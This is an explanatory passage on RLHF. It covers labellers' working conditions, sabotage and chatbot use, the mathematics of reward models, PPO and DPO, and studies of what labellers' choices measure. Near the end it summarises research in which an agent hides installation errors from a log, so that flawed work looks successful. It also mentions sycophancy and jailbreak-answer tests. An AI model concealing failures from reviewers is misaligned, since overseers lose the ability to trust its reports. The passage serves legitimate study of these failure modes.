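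The resulting errors would also tend to share the chatbot's biases, which may include a preference for the "AI-speak" that people on Project Lily are asked to penalise. Collecting more labels averages out many of the scattered mistakes that tired people make, but it wouldn't remove the influence of a chatbot that several hundred contractors had all consulted.

OpenAI's projects employ a second layer of contractors to check the work of the first. To spot AI use, these checkers are instructed to look at the overall pattern of clues, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished very quickly, and not rely on a single one. They may not use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They also may not tell a contractor why they are suspicious, since this would make AI use easier to hide.

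Most of these clues are in the written comments, so someone who writes their own comment but takes the score from a chatbot leaves little trace apart from speed. A careful worker whose prose sounds like a chatbot's may come under suspicion and never learn why. Contractors often post examples in Slack and ask whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but people presumably post the examples that already look suspicious. None of this shows how common the practice is. One contractor spoke of "tons" of people caught in a group of thousands, which could mean one in a hundred or one in five.

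### Random choices and deliberate sabotage

A fourth contractor told Cox that they choose answers at random or pick the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The contractor had worked on models for several AI companies, but Cox doesn't name OpenAI among them.

They may be right if such workers are rare. Suppose careful labellers choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. If one judgement in ten is random, the better answer wins 77% of comparisons (nine tenths of 80%, plus one tenth of 50%). If that judgement instead comes from a saboteur who spots the better answer just as often but picks the other one, the figure is 74%. Sabotage lowers the figure by exactly twice as much as random clicking, whatever the starting figure. In both cases the better answer still wins most of the time, so a reward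 model would learn the right order but with a smaller gap between the two scores. Saboteurs would have to make half of all judgements to erase the signal.

This assumes that bad judgements are spread evenly over the data, which may not be true. A few prolific workers can supply most of a dataset, as Anthropic found on Mechanical Turk. If a saboteur were one of the few labellers handling a narrow topic, such as questions about tax law in Portuguese, the reward model could learn to rank answers on that topic wrongly even though it looked fine on average.

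Having several people judge the same pair offers some protection against bad-faith labelling. NVIDIA kept only the three closest judgements of each HelpSteer3 pair, which would often have excluded the judgement of one person clicking at random. This check is much weaker against AI use, because two contractors who ask the same chatbot will tend to agree. Collecting several judgements also multiplies the cost. One worker's confession can't show how common sabotage is, and the noise researchers have measured in preference data comes from many sources besides bad faith.

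### Pay and time limits

Reported pay in the US varies widely. Tech Times UK gives more than $50 an hour for Project Lily, while *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median wage of $15 an hour. At a median of 29 paid hours a week, that is $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. The study, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced that September, combined a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 in-depth interviews. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, produced it with TechEquity, a group that campaigns on the economic effects of the technology industry.

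Two thirds of these workers also reported spending at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they are paid when there are no tasks. Someone on the median wage and hours who waits three unpaid hours each week effectively earns about $13.60 an hour.

In the study, more than half of the workers who have an estimated time for each task felt that it is often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly get tasks they haven't had adequate training for. Workers who are short of time can still see which answer is better organised or sounds more confident, but they are likely to skip checks that take minutes, such as looking up a drug dose or running a piece of code. Labels made in a hurry would then depend more on how an answer reads than on whether it is correct.

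The percentages shouldn't be read as figures for the whole industry. The form respondents filled in, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, describes participation as voluntary and lists supporting worker organisations among the survey's goals, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also did many kinds of work on AI systems. One worker quoted in the study rates the quality of Google's search results, which is different from comparing a chatbot's answers.

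The Guardian found similar pressure among people who rate Google's AI products. Varsha Bansal's September 2025 article, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), reports that a recruiter approached Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, in 2024 about a vaguely titled writing job. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, the contractor GlobalLogic took on thousands of US raters for Google at $16 to $21 an hour. One rater said she felt pressure to work faster while handling topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and pictured someone newly diagnosed searching for the text she was editing.

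Ten of the trainers told the Guardian they had become disillusioned with their jobs. Within about a week, Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* relayed another report that hundreds of Google's AI workers had lost their jobs during a dispute over conditions. In an earlier Bloomberg investigation, relayed in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, raters for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, described reviewing answers at great speed for as little as $14 an hour.

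Google told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these raters evaluate finished systems and don't take part in RLHF. But ratings can also have an indirect effect. If a company uses them to compare two versions of a model and releases the winner, they shape what the public gets, even if no reward model learns from them. The raters can't easily settle how Google uses their ratings, because they see only the task on their screen.

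### Toxicity labelling in Kenya

The best-known story about the people behind ChatGPT, published by TIME in January 2023, is about a different job from RLHF labelling. It covered workers in Kenya whom the outsourcing company Sama employed on a contract for OpenAI. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they took home as little as $1.32 an hour to review tens of thousands of passages containing hate speech and detailed descriptions of murder, rape and child sexual abuse.

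These workers' labels trained a system to recognise toxic text so that OpenAI could filter it out. This kind of filter learns from passages that people have sorted into categories like hate speech. The workers weren't choosing the better of two ChatGPT answers, which is the kind of labelling used to train a reward model. The filter can block an answer but, unlike a reward model, it can't rank two harmless explanations of the Moon landing by clarity.

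Accounts of RLHF often treat filter labelling and comparing answers as the same job, which makes the Kenyan wage look like the usual pay for comparisons. TIME's report is good evidence about how OpenAI made ChatGPT less toxic and how that work harmed the people who did it, but not about who taught ChatGPT its style of answering. InstructGPT's comparisons came from a different group of contractors, whom OpenAI had screened for that job. Disturbing material also turns up outside filter work, as the Copilot contractors' messages show.

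### Hiring for expertise

Mercor, which belongs to a newer part of the market, told Cox that it hires experts for "their expertise and judgement", and gives this as the reason for its ban on AI. A general reader can say which of two stories is more fun, but comparing two answers about a tax treaty or a proof takes someone who could spot a mistake in them.

Developers also want more from these people than their judgements. In January 2026, Storyboard18 relayed reports that OpenAI was asking contractors to describe tasks from their past jobs and upload the actual files they had produced, rather than summaries. OpenAI told them to remove confidential and personal information with a special tool first. Lawyers warned that this leaves contractors to decide what counts as confidential, and OpenAI declined to comment. Developers can use a real budget or legal memo to create a realistic task or as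 an example of a good result, without anyone having to compare two answers. The request also lends some support to a worry in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, where 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

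## The mathematics of learning from comparisons

The same few equations apply to every comparison, whether it came from a screened expert or a contractor clicking at random. Suppose four labellers read the simple explanation of the Moon landing (answer A) and the technical one (answer B), and three of them choose A. The equations convert that vote into a difference between the two answers' scores, and then convert that difference into a change in how often the chatbot gives each answer.

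### From votes to scores

Let x stand for a prompt, y for any answer to it, and r(x, y) for the reward, which is the score the reward model gives that answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns the gap z between the two scores into P(A beats B), the probability that a labeller prefers A to B. Here exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows.

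Lambert also gives an equivalent form, in which each answer has a positive strength and wins in proportion to it. If A has three times B's strength, it wins three comparisons in four. The score is the natural logarithm (ln, the inverse of exp) of the strength, so a 3-to-1 vote corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10.

This is a strong assumption about people. If labellers prefer answer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 9 to 1, but a real group might not vote that way. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and says it has remained in use because it worked in early RLHF.

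To fit the scores, the developer adjusts the reward model to reduce a number called the loss. For one comparison it is:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores much lower. Averaged over the four votes, it is 0.69 if A and B have equal scores. It reaches its minimum of 0.56 if A leads by 1.10, where the predicted share of labellers choosing A matches the observed 75%. If A leads by 3, the loss is 0.80, higher than for equal scores, because that gap implies that 95% of labellers would choose A.

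The logarithm keeps the best gap finite. If the developer simply maximised the average probability of the labellers' choices, the best gap would be infinite, because more confidence in A would raise that probability in three comparisons for every one in which it lowered it. With the logarithm, a confident mistake lowers the average far more than a confident success raises it.

But even this loss has no minimum when all four labellers choose A, because widening the gap between the two responses' scores always lowers it slightly. Developers usually train the reward model on each comparison only once, which helps keep it from fitting the comparisons too closely.

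### Why only the gap counts

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't change it. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100. The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, so if an explanation of volcanoes scores 5 and the simple account of the Moon landing scores 1.10, the first isn't necessarily the better answer.

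*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. It proves that equivalent rewards predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, so standard RLHF does not need to determine this difference.

An arbitrary constant in the reward can matter in other methods. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that favours reward models under which the best policy would earn more. The constant would distort that total, so the method subtracts the average reward of a fixed policy, which cancels the constant. Without this step, the method could not have a guarantee on regret, the reward a system loses while it is still learning.

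### The best policy for a given reward

Now let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises, on average over prompts:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y|x) × r(x, y). The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the sum, over the same answers, of π(y|x) × ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

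Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference model gives each 50% of the time, and A scores 1.10 while B scores 0. Giving A more often raises the expected reward, but it also raises the KL divergence, slowly at first and then faster.

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Total if β = 1 | Total if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
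| 90% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The best policy gives A 75% of the time when β is 1 and 90% of the time when β is 0.5. An exact formula gives the same result for any number of answers:

π★(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π★ is the best policy, and Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 100%. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and B's is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so A gets three quarters of the probability. With β = 0.5, the exponent doubles, so the 3 becomes 3² = 9 and A gets nine tenths.

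Lambert sets out the proof, which rewrites the objective for one prompt as β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π★). The policy does not affect the first term. The second term is zero when π equals π★ and negative otherwise, so π★ maximizes the objective. In the example with β = 1, Z(x) is 2, so the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the highest total in that column.

Under this formula, the result depends heavily on the reference model. If that model had given A a probability of only 10%, the same votes with β = 1 would raise it to 25%, and the chatbot would still usually give the technical explanation. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score.

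RLHF needn't preserve the proportions of labellers' preferences. Three in four labellers preferred A, but with β = 0.5 the chatbot gives A nine times in ten. As β approaches zero, so does the chance that the chatbot gives B, although a quarter of labellers preferred it. A small β also magnifies any error in the scores. Experiments that fit curves to over-optimisation measure this effect directly.

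### How PPO approaches the solution

Developers can't calculate π★ directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and a model with 100,000 tokens to choose from can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. Developers instead approximate π★ by trial and error, using policy-gradient methods.

The policy generates some answers, and each answer's reward is its score minus β × ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], the KL penalty for that answer. The algorithm subtracts an estimate of the policy's expected reward. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for answers whose reward exceeds the estimate, and updates make those answers more probable.

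The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so the penalty is initially zero. The reward is 1.10 for A and 0 for B, for an average of 0.55, so A has an advantage of +0.55 and B of −0.55. Updates therefore raise A's probability. When it reaches 75%, the rewards after the penalty, with β = 1, are 1.10 − ln 1.5 for A and 0 − ln 0.5 for B, which both come to 0.69. Neither has an advantage, so the policy stops changing.

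The danger is a step that goes too far. Writing answers is expensive, so developers like to make several updates from each batch, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that doing this naively often changed a policy destructively. Their method, PPO, limits what an update can gain from one batch. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of:

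min[ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage]

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and min takes the smaller of the two products. Schulman and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2. With that value, if the policy wrote A with a probability of 50%, raising the probability beyond 60% adds nothing to A's term. If the policy reaches 60%, the limit for A in the next batch is 72%. Because of min, the limit applies only to changes that would improve the objective. An update that makes a good answer less likely still lowers the objective by the full amount.

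Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit on updates and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. A KL penalty in place of clipping reached 0.74 at best. That penalty measures distance from the policy before the latest update, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures distance from the fixed reference model. Many small updates, each within PPO's limit, can still move a chatbot far from its starting point, so clipping doesn't replace the reference model.

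In a language model, PPO applies the formula to each token and uses another copy of the model to predict the reward still to come. A newer method, GRPO, drops this copy and instead has the policy generate several answers to the same prompt, then compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved to verifiable rewards, and that many recipes for reasoning models omit them. Omitting the penalty is probably safer when the reward comes from checking a sum than when it comes from a model's prediction of what people like.

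Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that PPO approximates the exact solution only if it runs nearly to completion on a sufficiently flexible model. They use the formula to work out when optimisation will increase agreement with the user. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value means stronger optimisation.)

### How DPO removes the reward model

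DPO starts from the formula for the best policy and runs it backwards. The formula gives the policy that suits a certain reward. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward that a certain policy would suit:

r(x, y) = β ln[π★(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The second term still contains the sum that nobody can calculate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for A and B, and comparisons can't detect a constant of this kind. It disappears when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the remaining gap into the reward model's loss, and replacing π★ with the policy in training, gives the DPO loss:

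loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − β ln[π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)])

The policy and the reference model can calculate all four probabilities for any two answers, so the policy doesn't have to write new ones during training. The method still has an implicit reward, which is how much the policy has raised an answer's probability above the reference model's.

In the example with β = 1, a policy that gives A a probability of 75% has an implied gap of ln(0.75/0.5) − ln(0.25/0.5), which is ln 3. With β = 0.5, a policy that gives A 90% has a gap of half of ln 9, which is also ln 3. DPO ends at the same policies as the exact solution.

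The size of each update shows why the gap stops growing at ln 3. A comparison has more weight the more the policy's implied rewards contradict it. At the start the policy has no preference, so each of the four votes has a weight of 0.5, and the three for A outweigh the one for B. When the gap reaches ln 3, the three votes for A have a weight of 0.25 each, for a total of 0.75, which equals the weight of the single vote for B.

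Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's way of writing the reward can represent any reward function, apart from differences that don't affect which policy is best. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. But the proof applies only to the end point of completely successful training, and two problems arise before that point.

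The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of A has changed relative to that of B. If these were the only possible answers, one would have to become less likely as the other became more likely. But suppose the reference model gives A and B 10% each and spreads the other 80% over answers that no labeller saw. With β = 1, training could lower A to 6% and B to 2%. Their ratio would then be 3 to 1, which matches the votes, but both would be less likely than before and the unseen answers would have 92%. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both answers fall and the rejected one falls further, and says that its practical effect is not well known. The pattern may help explain why methods that score newly written answers can outperform DPO.

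Unanimous votes cause the other problem. If all four labellers choose A, the gap that minimizes the loss is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty then no longer keeps the policy near the reference model. Some variants of DPO correct for this, for example by assuming that a fixed share of the labels are wrong.

### When labellers want different things

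A 3-to-1 vote for A can come from four labellers who all lean towards A but occasionally pick B, or from three who always want A and one who always wants B. The reward model gives A the same lead of 1.10 in both cases. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't an input to the reward model.

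Comparisons also don't record how strongly each labeller prefers an answer. Suppose three labellers value A at 6 and B at 5, while the fourth, who needs the technical details, values A at 0 and B at 10. A averages 4.5 and B averages 6.25, yet A wins the vote and gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

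A better algorithm can't solve this using the same data. If the fourth labeller had valued B at 1 instead of 10, B's average would be 4 and A would be the better answer, but all four votes would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers correctly by average value.

They also prove that the standard method instead ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons an answer wins against all the others. This happens because, when the loss is at its minimum, each answer's total wins predicted from the scores equal its actual total. An answer that wins more often overall therefore gets a higher score, even if it loses to a particular rival.

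Ranking answers by their average win rate can overturn a majority preference. Suppose labellers also compare three more explanations of the Moon landing, C, D and E. Three of the four labellers rank the answers A, B, C, D, E, and the fourth ranks them B, C, D, E, A. A wins 75% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, so its average win rate is 75%. B wins only 25% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, D and E, so its average is 81%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although A would have won if labellers had compared only A and B. The model's fitted scores imply that about 58% of labellers would choose B over A, when only 25% do.

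The example also shows how a labeller could gain by lying. Suppose the fourth labeller's honest order was B, A, C, D, E. Reporting that order would give A an average of 94%, the top score. By ranking A last instead, the labeller moves B to the top. This incentive to lie is a well-known weakness of Borda count.

These results assume unlimited comparisons, equally common pairs, a mild penalty on large scores, and a reward model that can fit any set of scores. In practice, labellers see only a few answers to each prompt, and a labeller who wanted to cheat would seldom know how the others had voted. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning as a form of collective choice, relays a further objection from Dai and Fleisig: an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a chatbot has a vast number of related answers to choose from, and the chatbot changes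 as the data come in. The Borda theorem shows what the standard loss optimizes for when people disagree, but not how far any actual chatbot has departed from what most people want or from what would serve them best on average.

### How much the disagreement matters

A rough average is often good enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by average value if the variation between labellers follows the same well-behaved pattern for every answer. Many everyday requests may come close to meeting this condition. People differ in how much they care about a clear explanation, for example, but few prefer a muddled one. Outside labellers liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as its own labellers did. A rough average also has an advantage, since a method that gave full weight to strength of feeling could favour whoever held the most extreme views.

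A single score can't show that an answer suits some people very well and others badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model give a distribution of scores instead. The developer can then train the chatbot on a cautious value near the bottom of the distribution rather than the average.

They tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons, without marking which pairs labellers had judged for helpfulness and which for harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25% of cases. One version of the new model, which scored each answer by a value only 1% of the way up its distribution, did so in 13%, and it was almost as good at predicting which answers people found more helpful (66% against 68%). The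 same model preferred the harmful answer in 32% of cases when it used averages, so the improvement came from using the low value. The test covered only the reward models' preferences, and a chatbot trained on them might behave differently.

Caution has a drawback too. In the example with two answers, the fourth labeller's strong dislike of A could rule it out for everyone. A personalised reward would avoid this by taking the user as an input, so that three people get the simple explanation and the fourth gets the technical one. But it needs enough comparisons from each person or type of person, and it can't settle questions where a developer wants the same answer for everyone, such as whether to help someone make a weapon.

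Richer feedback could restore some of the lost information. If labellers could report how much they valued each answer on a common scale, ordinary regression would recover the average value. No such scale exists, so developers have used approximate ones. The loss for Llama 2's reward model subtracted a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. In Lambert's illustration, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3, so the model has to separate the scores by 3 more to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefits diminished at scale. The Bradley–Terry model can also be extended to complete rankings, but a ranking still doesn't show how much better the first answer is than the second.

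### When labellers can't see everything

A reward model can be wrong even when it is trained on the ratings of a single labeller with consistent tastes, if the labeller can't see part of the work being rated. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT reading web pages that the user never sees, so the user rates the answer without knowing whether it reflects what the pages said.

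Their main example is an AI agent that installs software. The labeller sees only a log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it. An empty log could mean that the agent never tried to install the second of two programs, or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose that skipping the program is worth 0 to the labeller, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because it is harder to fix. The labeller sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so the run looks to be worth −0.4. That is 1.6 more than a visible error, so under the Bradley–Terry model the labeller picks the hidden failure over the visible one 83% of the time. A labeller who could see everything would pick it 12% of the time. In this example, hiding an error makes a run look better as long as the labeller thinks an empty log has less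 than a 50% chance of concealing a failure.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version. RLHF in this setting finds the policy whose work looks best, and how good work looks equals its true value, plus any overestimate by the labeller, minus any underestimate. If a policy looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, then the labeller either overestimates it more on average or underestimates it less. They call the first case deceptive inflation, and the hidden errors are an example. They call the second case overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to look better. For example, an agent might fill the log with details the labeller doesn't want, because a suspicious labeller would otherwise assume it had done nothing.

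"Deceptive" here refers to the effect on the labeller's beliefs, whether or not the agent intends it. The result also applies to DPO, which trains on the same choices.

The theorem covers policies that RLHF would reach with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, in settings where the same events always look the same to the labeller. It applies only when the policy that looks best isn't the best, and it gives no estimate of how large the harm will be. It also assumes that the labeller doesn't adjust to the policy. A labeller who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors, and reasoned perfectly from that, would judge it correctly on average. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the labeller optimistic in other ways, since real people also misjudge what they can see. In simulations of the software task, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the point the theory predicted,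 but the labeller was also simulated and the agent had only a few actions to choose from.

One remedy is for the training method to account for the labeller's beliefs, so that it treats an empty log as weak evidence of success. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this led to the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. The method requires knowing what labellers believe, but Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward if the labellers' choices contain enough information to determine it.

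Some preferences can't be learned from comparisons because the labeller doesn't see enough of what the agent did. A successful installation, for example, leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons of logs can reveal how much the labeller would object to the suppression. The developer then has to show the labeller more. It could pay for full inspection of some of the work and rely on logs for the rest. Labellers could also ask the agent what it did, but nobody yet has a reliable way to extract all the information a model has.

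## Studies of what labellers' choices measure

The equations treat each recorded choice as noisy evidence of scores the answers already have. This works only if labellers have a fairly stable preference between the two answers and the developer wants the chatbot to satisfy that preference. A labeller may prefer the longer explanation of the Moon landing because it looks thorough, but the developer learns little from that choice about which explanation a six-year-old would follow.

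### How often labellers agree

The simplest check is to have two people judge the same pair of answers. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. In 2022, InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and outside labellers, who took no screening test, agreed about 77% of the time. Anthropic reported about 63% that year, but for agreement between its researchers and its workers.

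An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each labeller independently finds it 84% of the time. Two labellers will then agree in 73% of cases. They will agree equally often if everyone makes the same choice on 46% of pairs and people split evenly, as a matter of taste, on the rest. Better instructions would reduce disagreement that comes from mistakes but would only hide differences in taste.

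Recent agreement rates vary widely, partly because researchers treat disagreement differently. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports human agreement of nearly 80% on 300 prompts, compared with 60% to 75% in other work. For other datasets, researchers report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness scores was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA discarded the judgements that differed most and its vendor checked the work. NVIDIA later filtered HelpSteer3's preferences in the same way, and Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for those that remained.

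In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues analysed all of HelpSteer2's individual judgements, including those NVIDIA had left out. They calculated a kappa of 0.389 for the preferences implied by labellers' scores, and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair.

### Error, ambiguity and taste

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys research on disagreement among labellers and traces it to the data (an ambiguous prompt, for example), the task (an unclear question or a confusing interface) and the labellers, who differ in background and taste and also make mistakes. Some of this variation is random, but the rest follows a pattern that a model could learn.

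In MultiPref, labellers disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs, even after the researchers left out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or tied. In HelpSteer2 the figure was 24%. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
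| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Labellers can disagree about one pair for several reasons, so the columns don't add up to 100%. In one case, a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer was an introduction in character and the other was a blank command line, and neither is wrong. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than carelessness, although they agreed only moderately with each other when classifying the causes (a kappa of about 0.6).

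In one set of experiments, reward models trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as decisively when labellers were divided as when they agreed, even if the training data included every individual vote.

### Whether people agree with themselves

People may disagree partly because each of them is unsure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had originally called an answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and a change to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. But if the result is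 typical, two labellers could disagree quite often without having different tastes.

Which model people prefer can also depend on whether they are asked to score or rank the models. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier for a public dataset called PRISM. Participants talked to four models at once, scored each conversation from 0 to 100 and also ranked the models. The highest-scoring model was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

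Participants' general views about how a chatbot should behave were steadier than their choices between two answers. When shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People easily agree with their own words, though, and 47% made changes, mostly small, when offered the chance.

### The argument from survey research

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should ask whether labellers' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. It draws on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question, asked months apart, were close to random. Many seemed to have no opinion but gave an answer anyway. Later researchers found that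 people often form a preference only when asked, from whatever comes to mind. For example, they choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate". People also interpret questions differently, so one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore sort responses into four types:

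- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference.
- A constructed preference is one the labeller forms on the spot, and it may change with the context.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions.
- A genuine preference reflects the labeller's own values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled.

To tell these apart, they propose asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the answers and checking whether a person's responses to related questions fit together. These tests wouldn't detect someone who always reads "helpful" in an unusual way, because that person's answers would be consistent. To find that, researchers would need to interview labellers or compare response patterns across groups.

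Their evidence comes from two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They also examined 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical and the scores still differed this much, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

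The 25 cases are 57% of the 44 inconsistent repeats, so they don't show what share of all PRISM's ratings lack a preference behind them. Some of the 25 may also have another explanation, because PRISM's participants often scored several replies side by side and a greeting may have looked better or worse depending on the replies beside it. People with no firm opinion about a greeting may still have one about medical advice.

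The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's scores of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 100 people's scores on three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. Less consistent people also gave lower harm scores on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases results in one direction. The link between inconsistency and lower scores could also be partly an effect of the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

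Both datasets consist of scores, but most RLHF uses comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be more direct than answering an abstract question, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent labellers would improve a reward model. Their argument is most convincing for questions about values, such as whether a reply about a politician is fair, and less convincing for questions such as whether an explanation is clear.

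### Opening words, format and confidence

Even when labellers' preferences are stable, they may prefer answers for the wrong reasons. Lambert warns that an answer's opening words can influence labellers too much, and that length and formatting habits also bias their choices. In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds that people would pick it by 1.57. This may not all be bias, since a longer reply may contain more useful information. When Kirk and colleagues held length constant, the best predictor of a high score was how specific and concrete a model's replies were, which is a better reason to prefer them than length. Agreement with the user also raised scores.

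The evidence on confidence is less clear. Anthropic's early reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent account of American presidential elections, which got the number of electors wrong, than to an admission of not knowing. It was trained on workers' choices, but the researchers wrote both replies themselves, and those replies may not have resembled the training data. In PRISM-X, models that took clear positions scored no higher than models that hedged, and people were only slightly more likely to rank the clear ones first, though having an opinion is different from sounding sure of a fact.

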